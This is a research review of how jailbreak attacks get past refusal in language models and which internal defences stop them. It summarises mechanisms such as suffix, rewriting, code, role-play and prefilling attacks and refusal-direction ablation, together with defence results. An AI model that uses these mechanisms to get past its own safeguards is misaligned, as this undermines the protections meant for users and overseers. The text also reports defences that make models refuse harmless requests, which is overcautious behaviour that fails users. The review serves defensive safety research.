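| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Kirch and colleagues infer from probes' failure on new attacks that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt. But a probe could also fail because it had learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on. In Gemma, the median attack worked on 4 per cent of requests and the best on 35 per cent. A few attacks therefore supply a disproportionate share of the successes in the training data, and a probe can do well by recognising their formats. This doesn't help it with an unfamiliar format, even if the new attack prevents refusal in the same way.

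The choice of threshold could add to the problem. Most of the left-out sets contained 300 prompts, which suggests they included every attempt with the attack rather than equal numbers of successes and failures. In Llama 3.2 3B, no attack worked on more than about 14 per cent of requests. On such a set, a probe that always predicted failure would be right at least about 86 per cent of the time. The actual probes were right far less often, so they must have predicted many successes that did not happen.

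Such a probe might still contain useful information. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 300 requests, and the probe scores every success higher than every failure. If the new format pushes all 300 scores above the threshold learned from other attacks, the probe predicts success every time and its accuracy is 10 per cent. Its AUROC is still 1, because AUROC depends only on the ranking.

The probes transferred much better in Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety training. Jailbreaks succeeded on Ministral about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 per cent on the other models. Its probes could therefore be trained on a larger balanced set, with roughly 4,500 examples compared with 800 to 2,000 for the others. The extra data may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's probes had the second-largest training set and transferred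 worst.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. With a linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of the probe's weights. With the other two, they repeatedly adjusted each activation so that the probe's output moved towards a chosen target:

x′ = x − η × gradient of the probe's loss at x

The loss measures the gap between the probe's output and the target. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The test used 100 plain harmful requests and settings that left MMLU scores almost unchanged. Without steering, the models complied with 21.0 per cent of the requests on average.

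| Probe | Compliance when steering towards jailbreak success | Compliance when steering towards failure |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 41.0% | 4.8% |
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |

The steering shows that the MLP probe picked up features that influence refusal, not just a way to recognise attack formats. It does not show that different attacks use different features, because Kirch and colleagues steered plain requests with probes trained on many attacks together. To compare with the transfer that Ball and colleagues found, they would have needed to train a probe on one attack and use it to stop another.

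They also take the MLP's advantage over the linear probe as evidence that the relevant features are non-linear. That advantage disappeared when they trained the probes on a single middle layer. Steering with the linear probe then raised compliance to 33.4 per cent in one direction and lowered it to 13.2 per cent in the other, while the MLP reached only 22.0 and 16.2 per cent. These runs had a looser quality check, which required coherent answers but not a stable MMLU score. Still, the evidence for non-linear features seems to depend on how they built the probes.

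Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist that their probes did not find.

### Different changes in the same attention heads

He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, compared seven attacks on three Llama and two Vicuna models by examining individual attention heads. They scored each head by its direct contribution to the model's opening word:

refusal score = contribution to a refusing word − contribution to an agreeing word

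In Llama 2 7B, the refusal word was "Sorry" and the agreement word was "Sure". One head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement on harmless ones. He et al. scaled the results so that 1 means the usual level on harmful requests for the refusal head, and the usual level on harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompt (Llama 2 7B) | Agreement head | Refusal head |
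|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and nesting) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (code task) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzz (evolved templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

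He et al. conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement, to different degrees. Their figures for Llama 2 7B fit this only loosely. GCG and PAIR strengthened the agreement head but left the refusal head at full strength. GPTFuzz weakened the refusal head and barely affected the agreement head. Only DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon had large effects on both.

The same attack can also affect two closely related models differently. ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon greatly weakened the refusal head in Llama 2 7B but not in Vicuna 7B, although He and colleagues found the important heads in the same places in both models. Zhao and colleagues found similar variation between models for template attacks.

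He and colleagues' main evidence for a general pattern is a correlation between how strongly a probe classified each jailbreak as harmless and a combined score for the heads, agreement minus refusal. The probe was trained to separate harmful from harmless requests, and the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in the five models. But jailbreaks can get fairly similar combined scores for different reasons. PAIR raised agreement and scored 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02, while GPTFuzz lowered refusal and scored 0.07 − 0.28 = −0.21.

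The two sides of the correlation are not fully independent either, because He and colleagues used the probe's direction to choose the words for scoring the heads. They also did not change the heads' activity to see whether refusal returned. A head's direct contribution excludes any influence it has through later layers, so this method could easily miss heads that help recognise harm early on.

Some attacks succeeded only after the model had begun to refuse. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strong during the opening words, then faded, and the model answered the request. Refusing words also remained likely through the last layer for successful PAIR prompts described by He and colleagues. This may help explain why Chua and colleagues found a high refusal signal for PAIR. If some of their successful prompts also produced a refusal before the harmful answer, a measurement at the start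 of the response would correctly show a refusal signal even though the attack eventually worked.

### Can one correction work against different causes?

The transfer that Ball and colleagues found would not require the attacks to make the same internal change. Suppose a model refuses whenever its pressure to refuse is greater than its pressure to comply. Two invented attacks tip the balance in different ways:

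| Prompt | Pressure to refuse | Pressure to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8 | 3 | Refuses |
| Attack A | 1 | 3 | Complies |
| Attack B | 8 | 10 | Complies |
| Attack A, with B's vector subtracted | 1 | −4 | Refuses |

Attack A's jailbreak vector is (−7, 0) and attack B's is (0, 7). The vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Subtracting B's vector still stops attack A because both attacks influence the same final decision. In Llama 2 7B, GPTFuzz somewhat resembles attack A, while GCG and PAIR resemble attack B.

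Ball and colleagues' results partly test this explanation. If a vector worked only by repairing a loss of harm recognition, it should have little effect on attacks that barely lower the harm signal. In Qwen, a role-play prompt that almost always succeeded lowered this signal relatively little, yet every jailbreak vector stopped all 20 examples. In MPT, jailbreaks changed the harm signal much less than in the other models, and steering still worked on most examples. Both results suggest steering can restore refusal without reversing the original cause. The Qwen result is weaker evidence because steering stopped nearly everything in that model and damaged its other abilities.

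This explanation doesn't account for the positive cosines. If real attacks differed as cleanly as A and B, their vectors would be nearly at right angles, but the average cosines were about 0.5 or higher. The vectors share something, although it may not be what prevents refusal. Most jailbreaks surround the request with extra instructions, and those instructions would change the activations even if the request were harmless. The Italian control changes the language without adding such instructions, so it can't rule out that they make the vectors similar. A better control would put harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks and compare the resulting vectors. If those were just as similar, we could infer little about refusal from the cosines.

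The probes may also have failed to transfer because they learned surface features. Wang and colleagues showed that harm probes can learn the phrasing of a dataset, and the attacks Kirch and colleagues used differ far more in form than ordinary requests do. A misplaced threshold could also explain the low accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B. These possibilities are reasons to doubt that the probes found separate mechanisms, but they aren't evidence that the attacks share one.

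The attention heads provide better evidence that the attacks really differ. He and colleagues selected the heads using ordinary harmful and harmless requests, so they cannot have been chosen for recognising particular jailbreaks, yet the attacks still affected them differently. Together with the steering results, this suggests that attacks make different changes that affect a common decision. Testing this would require correcting one signal at a time. For example, researchers could restore only the harm signal, then only the refusal signal, and compare which attacks each correction stops.

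### Measurements at different tokens

Some of the apparent conflicts may come from where researchers measured.

| Study | Tokens at which they measured activations | Main quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Last instruction token and last template token | Nearness to one group or another |
| Ball and colleagues | Last instruction token | Change compared with the plain request |
| Kirch and colleagues | Final prompt token | Prediction of jailbreak success |
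| He and colleagues | Final prompt token | Prediction of harmlessness |

Ball and colleagues report that jailbreaks, including GCG suffixes, lower the harm signal, while Zhao and colleagues found that the signal nearly always survives a suffix. Both can be right, because the signal can fall and still be positive. If adding a suffix reduced a plain request's harm score from 0.6 to 0.2, for example, Ball and colleagues would count the signal as suppressed, while Zhao and colleagues would count the model as still representing the request as harmful. The studies used different models, so the comparison is only rough.

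Measurements at the end of the instruction are not comparable across all attacks. Ball and colleagues found that the harm signal fell most in two attacks that place the harmful request among other tasks. Both prompts end with a harmless task, so the measured token follows harmless text. The model could have detected the harm several sentences earlier, and the signal could have weakened by the last task. When they computed the harmfulness direction from every instruction token instead of just the last one, the falls were smaller in every model except MPT.

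The final prompt token normally belongs to the chat template, where Zhao et al. found that activations reflect refusal more than harm. He et al. interpret their probe at this position as measuring the model's perception of harm, but it may largely measure whether the model is about to refuse. That would make its correlation with the refusal and agreement heads less surprising.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

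*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* introduces LOCA, a method that avoids choosing one token in advance. LOCA starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. The two usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens from the plain request until every token in the jailbreak has a counterpart. It then searches for sparse autoencoder features whose values it can copy from one prompt to the other.

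For each token and feature, it estimates how much a copy would help:

estimated change in mismatch = slope of the mismatch along the feature × (plain request's value − jailbreak's value)

The mismatch is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the first word of the answer. LOCA makes the change estimated to reduce it most, then recalculates the estimates before repeating, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

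In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed an average of six changes to restore refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. The most important changes in earlier layers were at tokens in the user's request, but in later layers LOCA relied almost entirely on punctuation and template tokens. The same jailbreak can therefore appear to have different causes depending on which layer and token a researcher examines.

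This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, because each change reverses a real difference between the two prompts and the model then refuses. But LOCA chooses the best change at each step, so a different, possibly smaller, set of changes might also work. It also targets the first word of the answer, so it could miss the cause when a model starts to refuse and then complies. To test for a shared mechanism, researchers could check whether the same features recur in explanations across attack families or only within each family.

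### A shared mechanism for producing harmful answers

Even attacks that prevent refusal in different ways have to end with the model writing a harmful answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* examines this later stage by removing individual weights from the model. It scores each weight on a set of harmful answers:

score = weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight

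The loss here is higher when the model assigns the harmful answer a lower probability. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make that answer less likely. The researchers zeroed the weights that most supported harmful answers, except those that were important for ordinary tasks.

Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect.

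Weights identified using one kind of harmful request also contributed to other kinds of harmful output. For example, removing the weights found with malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

Part of the effect came from increased caution, and the altered models refused more harmless financial questions. But they still gave fewer harmful answers when the researchers disabled refusal too, often producing incoherent text instead of usable instructions. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The removed weights therefore seem to help produce harmful answers without storing the underlying knowledge.

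This mechanism is shared across kinds of harm, but it operates after an attack has got past refusal, so the attacks could have got there by one route or several. The mechanism is also not complete, because the model needs its general language abilities to write the answer. It seems to depend on training as well. In successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, the weights for harmful answers became easier to separate from those for ordinary tasks as alignment training progressed, especially after the model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

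## Does repairing one route protect against the others?

Each defence changes something in a model, so testing which attacks then stop working can help show whether the three routes are separate. If they are, a repair aimed at one route should help most against the attack families that use it, whereas a good repair should weaken every attack if they all depend on the same mechanism.

The table gives predictions for four defences. Those for HARC, refusal-ablation training and Latent Guard come from the measurements of individual attacks. The one for activation capping follows from the hypothesis that role-play works by moving the model away from its assistant character.

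| Defence | What it does | Should help most against | Should help least against |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARC | Trains harm and refusal signals to rise together | Role-play and rewriting, which leave one signal high | Code attacks, which leave both low |
| Refusal-ablation training | Trains the model to refuse without its usual refusal direction | Suffixes, which suppress refusal | Rewriting and code attacks, which hide the harm |
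| Activation capping | Keeps the model close to its assistant character | Role-play | Suffixes and encoding |
| Latent Guard | Flags prompts with a high harm signal | Suffixes | Rewriting and code attacks |

Averages would hide these differences, so the results below are for individual attacks.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is the fine-tuning method that Chua and colleagues built on their map of harm and refusal signals. For each training prompt, they measure two cosines:

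p_harm = cos(activation at the instruction-end position, harmfulness direction)

p_ref = cos(activation at the answer-start position, refusal direction)

The loss, which training tries to reduce, depends on whether the prompt is harmful:

harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Suppose a rewritten harmful request has a harm cosine of −0.1 and a refusal cosine of 0.4. Its loss is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, mostly because of the missing harm signal. The loss reaches zero only when both cosines are at least 0.5. The penalties are separate, so training on this loss raises both signals on harmful prompts without requiring one to cause the other.

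Chua and colleagues added a matching pair of penalties on the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, because some attacks hide the harm in the prompt but not in the answer. Two more loss terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.

They tested four attacks with 100 harmful requests each. GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 5, and they rescaled the average grade to run from 0 to 1. They call the result an attack success rate, but a score of 0.29 means an average grade of 2.16, not that 29 per cent of attacks succeeded.

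| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.785 → 0.008 | 0.748 → 0.140 | 0.605 → 0.047 |
| PAP (persuasive rewriting) | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.788 → 0.005 | 0.728 → 0.040 | 0.647 → 0.095 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.213 → 0.000 | 0.637 → 0.010 | 0.208 → 0.013 |
| CodeAttack (code task) | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.632 → 0.438 |

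Both the attack scores and the internal measurements fit the prediction. In the two smaller models, HARC cut the scores of the other three attacks by 81 to 98 per cent, but CodeAttack's by only 17 to 18 per cent. In the internal measurements, PAIR and DAN role-play prompts moved towards the plain harmful requests after training, while CodeAttack prompts stayed with the harmless ones. Chua and colleagues did not report how often DAN still succeeded, and they did not test optimised suffixes.

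They attribute CodeAttack's resistance to its activations being almost at right angles to both directions, which they say gives the loss almost nothing to amplify. The formula doesn't support this. A cosine changes fastest when the two vectors are at right angles, so the loss would push strongly on such prompts if they were in the harmful training set. That set contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts, so a simpler explanation is that what the model learned did not carry over to requests written as code.

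Defences other than HARC were also weak against CodeAttack. On Llama 3.1 8B, CodeAttack was the most successful of the four attacks against every fine-tuned version of the model that Chua and colleagues tested. Ordinary refusal training reduced PAIR's score to 0.047 but raised CodeAttack's from 0.350 to 0.455. CodeAttack evidently differs from the other attacks in some way that matters for training.

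Removing parts of the loss gives a closer test of the theory behind HARC. The averages below cover PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack.

| Signals trained | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, CodeAttack | Qwen 2.5 7B, average | Qwen 2.5 7B, CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.233 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.490 |
| Prompt only | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.270 |
| Answer only | 0.113 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.330 |
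| Prompt and answer | 0.120 | 0.290 | 0.173 | 0.340 |

Training either pair of signals gave more protection than refusal examples alone, including against CodeAttack. But removing the answer-side penalties did not raise the average attack score on Llama and lowered it on Qwen. CodeAttack was also slightly less successful on both models without the penalties, although they should help to stop it. These figures contradict Chua and colleagues' conclusion that both pairs are needed against attacks that suppress both signals in the prompt.

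Further training on pairs of better and worse answers also affected the attacks differently. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered CodeAttack's score from 0.340 to 0.190 but raised PAIR's from 0.140 to 0.350.

Whether HARC makes a model refuse more harmless requests depends on the model. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 10.9 to 3.5 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 9.1 to 2.6 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Qwen 2.5 72B, refusals on another set, CoCoNot, rose from 2.7 to 14.8 per cent. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who knew about it and designed prompts to get around it. They found that someone able to change the weights could undo HARC with about 160 harmful training examples.

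### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, aimed more directly at the suppressed refusal signal. Their method, DeepRefusal, finds a refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did, then removes it at random while training the model to refuse:

x′ = x − Q M (r̂ · x) r̂

Q is 1 if the method selects the layer and 0 otherwise, and M is defined the same way for the token. Each is 1 with probability one half, so on average the method removes the component along the refusal direction from a quarter of the activations. The model still has to refuse, which favours any other way of producing a refusal.

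DeepRefusal also trains the model to switch to refusing after a harmful request and the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. This second component targets forced openings and follows earlier work by Qi and colleagues. Xie and colleagues tested each component separately on Llama 3 8B, an unusually direct test of whether repairing one route protects against the others. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

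| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With harmful openings | With random ablation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled harmful opening | 86.8 | 82.7 | 3.0 | 83.7 | 0.4 |
| Refusal direction removed | 92.5 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 24.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 |
| CodeAttack | 87.1 | 58.8 | 46.7 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Handwritten templates | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

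Training on harmful openings almost eliminated prefilling attacks but did little against removal of the refusal direction. Random ablation protected against removal of the direction but did little against prefilling. A model can therefore learn to refuse without its usual refusal direction and still fail to recover from a harmful opening.

Training made GCG much less effective only when it combined the two repairs. This fits the evidence that suffixes both weaken the refusal signal and make an agreeable opening likely, so a model may need both repairs to resist them. But neither repair explains why ordinary refusal training raised GCG's success rate from 24 to 62 per cent. The test used only 100 requests, but when it was repeated with three random seeds, GCG's average success rate against the full method was similarly low, at 3 per cent.

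The CodeAttack result goes against the prediction. In measurements by Chua and colleagues, this attack left little sign of harm in the prompt, so repairing refusal should have helped little, but random ablation cut the attack's success rate to 5.2 per cent. The model may have learned to use other information about harm that a single harmfulness direction misses. It may also have learned to refuse the code format itself, which Xie and colleagues could have checked by including harmless requests in the same format.

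Results for the full method on three other models were mostly similar, with one large exception:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled harmful opening | 30.1 → 0.0% | 95.8 → 0.2% | 17.5 → 0.0% |
| GCG | 34.0 → 6.0% | 82.0 → 8.0% | 46.0 → 0.0% |
| CodeAttack | 49.0 → 0.0% | 86.5 → 73.5% | 89.6 → 0.0% |
| Handwritten templates | 7.6 → 0.0% | 82.8 → 1.5% | 10.6 → 0.0% |

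In Mistral, CodeAttack kept most of its success while the other attacks almost stopped working. In Llama 2, ordinary refusal training had already reduced CodeAttack's success rate to 0.4 per cent, so the special training could not lower it much further. Only Llama 3 and Gemma provide evidence that random ablation itself helps against CodeAttack.

On Llama 3 8B, the defence also cut the success rates of harmful requests in Tamil, Marathi, Malayalam, French and Chinese from 20–29 per cent to below 1 per cent.

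DeepRefusal models refused between 8.5 and 30.5 per cent of 200 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, depending on the model. Xie and colleagues give no figures for the original models, so the increase is unknown. Llama 3 refused more harmless requests as ablation became more frequent, from 20.0 per cent with no ablation to 28.5 per cent at a probability of one half and 49.5 per cent when ablation always occurred. The full method also lowered Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 6.89 to 5.94.

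Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal against an adaptive attacker who recomputes the refusal direction on the defended model and removes it. This worked on 0.2 per cent of requests with Llama 3 but on 36.9 per cent with Llama 2. On Llama 3, they also removed directions constructed to be independent of one another, as Wollschläger and colleagues had. The success rate of this attack was 46.8 per cent before the defence and zero after it. Both attacks require access to the model's internals, so the results don't show how well DeepRefusal would resist someone designing new prompts to get around it.

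### Keeping the model in its assistant character

The third repair leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. It uses the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how close a model is to its default assistant character and that researchers found by comparing its usual answers with answers in 275 other roles. Activation capping prevents the projection on this axis from falling below a threshold τ:

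x′ = x − min(v · x − τ, 0) v

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1. If τ is 4 and a role-play prompt brings the projection down to 1, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and restores the projection to 4. It leaves a projection of 6 unchanged. Despite the name, the rule sets a floor on how assistant-like the activation can be.

The researchers applied the rule at every token, in eight of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ to a percentile of the projections from 912,000 answers, some in the assistant's character and others in different roles. The 25th percentile worked best and was close to the assistant's typical value.

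In tests on 1,100 combinations of a persona instruction and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm, capping reduced the number of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Combined performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so performance on new prompts might be worse.

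Many attacks still worked with capping. Without it, persona prompts succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time across the two models and Gemma 2 27B. A 60 per cent reduction would leave success rates of roughly 26 to 35 per cent.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers steered models towards their assistant character. Harmful answers fell substantially, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly redirected the user instead. For example, when an "eco-extremist" persona asked how to disrupt a business, Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. These results suggest that the steering does more than restore refusal. This fits a separate route through character, although a weak refusal signal could also contribute to a cautious answer.

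The researchers did not test capping on suffixes, encoded requests or persuasive rewrites without a persona, so the result shows that the Assistant Axis matters for persona attacks but not whether it matters for other kinds. They also did not test attackers who adapted to the cap, or report how often capping made the models refuse harmless requests, although the stable benchmark scores make a large increase in such refusals unlikely.

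### Reading the internal signal instead of changing it

A detector can stop a jailbreak even if the model itself still fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, on their harmfulness score. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and no separate safety model.

As predicted, it caught nearly all successful suffix attacks but missed many persuasive rewrites. This weakness was clearest in the Llama models, while Qwen2 had more trouble with templates.

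These results are not independent evidence for separate routes, because Latent Guard uses the same harmfulness score that first suggested which attacks hide harm. If that score measures harm badly on unfamiliar prompts, the theory and the detector will both be wrong in the same way. Llama Guard 3 provides some outside evidence because it classifies the text itself. It caught 91.4 per cent of the successful template attacks on Qwen2, so most of those prompts were recognisably harmful even though Qwen2's own signal often failed to show it.

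Zhao and colleagues measured false alarms on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. Latent Guard flagged none of these in Llama 2, 21.5 per cent in Llama 3 and 8.4 per cent in Qwen2, so it was less cautious than the models themselves on these requests. The harmfulness score survives fine-tuning, but this is little evidence that it would withstand prompts written specifically to lower it.

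Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier for each layer to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, using 20 patterns extracted from the activations. If a layer's classifier gives a new prompt a jailbreak probability above 0.7, their method skips that layer's output. They applied it to a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which others had already removed refusal.

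The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 ordinary prompts. Skipping only attention outputs stopped 61 and disrupted 8. Kadali and Papalexakis count incoherent output as a successful defence against a jailbreak, so the model may have produced nothing usable in some of these cases. They also don't report how often the jailbreaks succeed without the intervention.

Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play. The test set consisted mainly of such prompts and similar instructions, so they would probably make up most of the failures even if the character route did not need a different repair. Kadali and Papalexakis did not test GCG, PAIR, or attackers who tried to evade the classifiers.

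### Selective repairs can add up to general protection

The clearest evidence that a repair can be selective comes from Llama 3, where training affected harmful openings and refusal-direction removal differently. This was tested in only one model, but the training differed only in the ingredient being tested. HARC was also selective, with a weak effect on CodeAttack, but other defences had the same weakness. Activation capping has not been compared in the same way against other families, so we can't tell whether its protection is selective.

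Full DeepRefusal training gave the most general protection, almost eliminating every tested attack on Llama 3 and Gemma. When its two ingredients were tested separately, one protected against forced openings and the other against removal of the refusal direction. Together they covered more attacks than either did alone, so the full method's broad protection does not imply that the attacks share a single route.

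A model can also resist many attacks by refusing almost everything. RepBend, another defence that Chua and colleagues tested, reduced all four attack scores on Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.032 or less, but the model also refused every harmless request in both test sets. Refusing this broadly protects against every route at once, but it doesn't show how the attacks worked.

A repair that doesn't make the model refuse too often can still act after the routes have joined, which may be how subtracting one attack's jailbreak vector stops another attack. The layer-skipping defence is a more extreme case, because it can prevent a harmful answer without making the model refuse at all.

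A repair may also stop some attacks and not others because of how closely each resembles the training data. Training on harmful openings may protect against prefilling because prefilling creates the same situation, while code attacks may still work because they look unlike the training prompts. A better experiment would repair one signal using only plain requests, then test every attack family alongside harmless requests in the same formats. If the repair stopped only the attacks that had changed that signal, including attacks with very different wording, separate routes would be the more likely explanation.

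## Do these differences explain why robustness rankings diverge across attacks?

A ranking of models by robustness can change with the attack. This could be because models are better protected against some of the proposed routes past refusal than others, but the attacker's search, the grader or chance events during training could also explain it.

### How much the rankings change

Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on ten models, with one set of harmful requests and one grader, GPT-4o. AI agents had rebuilt each attack from its published description. Under the original settings, the rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. The results for three of the models varied widely:

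| Model | Average attack success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, looks by far the safest. Half of the attacks never worked on it. But Mousetrap, which hides the request behind a chain of decoding steps, succeeded 82 per cent of the time, and an attack that places the request in an invented crime report succeeded 51 per cent. The average success rate of the other 28 attacks was about 5 per cent.

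GPT-5.1 has a much higher average attack success rate than GPT-OSS-120B, yet it resisted Mousetrap better. Fang and colleagues don't state GPT-5.1's Mousetrap rate in their text, but their averages imply an upper limit. Mousetrap is one of five attacks that sample many random variants of a prompt, and GPT-5.1's average for the five was 50.9 per cent. If the five attacks count equally, their rates add up to 254.5. Two versions of JailCon, an attack that mixes the request with a second task, contributed 94 and 90. That leaves 70.5 for the other three attacks, so Mousetrap's rate was at most 70.5 per cent.

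| Attack | GPT-5.1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| JailCon-CIT | 94% | 0% |
| Mousetrap | At most 70.5% | 82% |

GPT-5.1 also changes places with the older GPT-4, depending on how the attacker searches for a prompt:

| Type of search | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling random variants | 45.0% | 50.9% |
| Revising the prompt after each reply | 71.5% | 26.8% |

This reversal is less certain, because the first gap is only 5.9 points and the two JailCon versions account for most of GPT-5.1's total on sampling attacks. The other three sampling attacks average 23.5 per cent. The form of the prompt does not predict GPT-5.1's weak points any better. Its average over the 11 attacks that disguise the request was 26.0 per cent, but would be about 11 per cent without JailCon.

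The simplest model of such results would give every model a general level of robustness and every attack a general strength:

success rate = overall average + model effect + attack effect

The gap between two models would then be the same for every attack, so their ranking could not reverse. A reversal requires an interaction, meaning that an attack works better or worse on a particular model than these effects alone would imply. The proposed routes can explain why rankings diverge only if they account for these interactions.

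### What the routes would have to explain

Routes past refusal can explain rank reversals only if attack families use different routes and models differ in how well they block each one. Measurements inside the models should also predict which of two models will better resist an attack, even if that attack wasn't used to choose the measurements.

There is moderate evidence that different families of jailbreak get past refusal in different ways. Suffixes usually weaken the refusal signal but not the harm signal, while persuasive rewrites and code attacks often weaken the harm signal. However, some attacks change different signals in different models, and a correction computed from one attack can stop many others.

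There is less evidence that models differ in how well they resist attacks by each route, although training can create such a difference. When Xie and colleagues tested the two components of their training method separately on Llama 3 8B, training on harmful openings protected better against prefilling, and random ablation protected better against CodeAttack. The difference in training caused this rank reversal, but the result does not show that differences between models from separate developers arise the same way.

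Predicting the order of models is the hardest requirement. Fang and colleagues could not test this because they measured only the models' behaviour. They suggest that commercial assistants are more vulnerable to attacks written as code or queries because customers need them to handle structured requests, while GPT-OSS-120B may have had more conservative training. They could be right, but they are guessing about training from the success rates.

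### Success rates alongside internal measurements

Ball and colleagues measured both attack success and the harm signal in the same models, which allows a partial test. The table shows the success rates of seven of their attacks on 352 harmful requests.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot JSON (examples of unsafe answers in a data format) | 92.6% | 97.2% | 85.8% | 99.4% |
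| GCG suffix, optimised for each request and model | 85.5% | 86.4% | 58.8% | 12.8% |
| One fixed suffix | 3.1% | 36.9% | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Forced opening | 66.5% | 85.5% | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Ban on refusal wording | 83.5% | 72.7% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| Role-play as an amoral chatbot | 96.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% | 67.6% |
| Request placed among poems and other writing tasks | 32.7% | 51.7% | 30.1% | 62.8% |

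MPT was the hardest of the four models to break with the optimised suffixes and the easiest to break with the few-shot JSON attack. Ball and colleagues consider the suffixes' 12.8 per cent success rate on MPT an overestimate, so the true difference between the two attacks is probably larger.

MPT's ranking also changes between attacks of the same family. It was the hardest model to break with optimised suffixes but the easiest to break with the fixed one, while Vicuna 13B was highly vulnerable to optimised suffixes and almost immune to the fixed one. Similarly, forced openings worked best on MPT, but the closely related ban on refusal wording worked worst on it. If both kinds of suffix work through the same mechanism, differences in how well models resist that mechanism can't produce opposite rankings. The GCG search used to optimise suffixes may instead have worked poorly on MPT.

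In the main comparison of 13 attacks, largely the same attacks worked best on all three Vicuna and Qwen models. Rank correlations between these models, calculated from the published rates, are between 0.62 and 0.80. MPT's results show little correlation with theirs, with values between −0.07 and 0.19.

MPT also differs internally from the other models, in that successful jailbreaks lowered its harm signal much less. If the size of that drop determined vulnerability, MPT should have been the hardest model to break with most attacks. Among the four models, it had the lowest success rate on six attacks but the highest on four others. The comparison is rough, partly because the harmfulness direction Ball and colleagues found in MPT may not represent harmfulness well.

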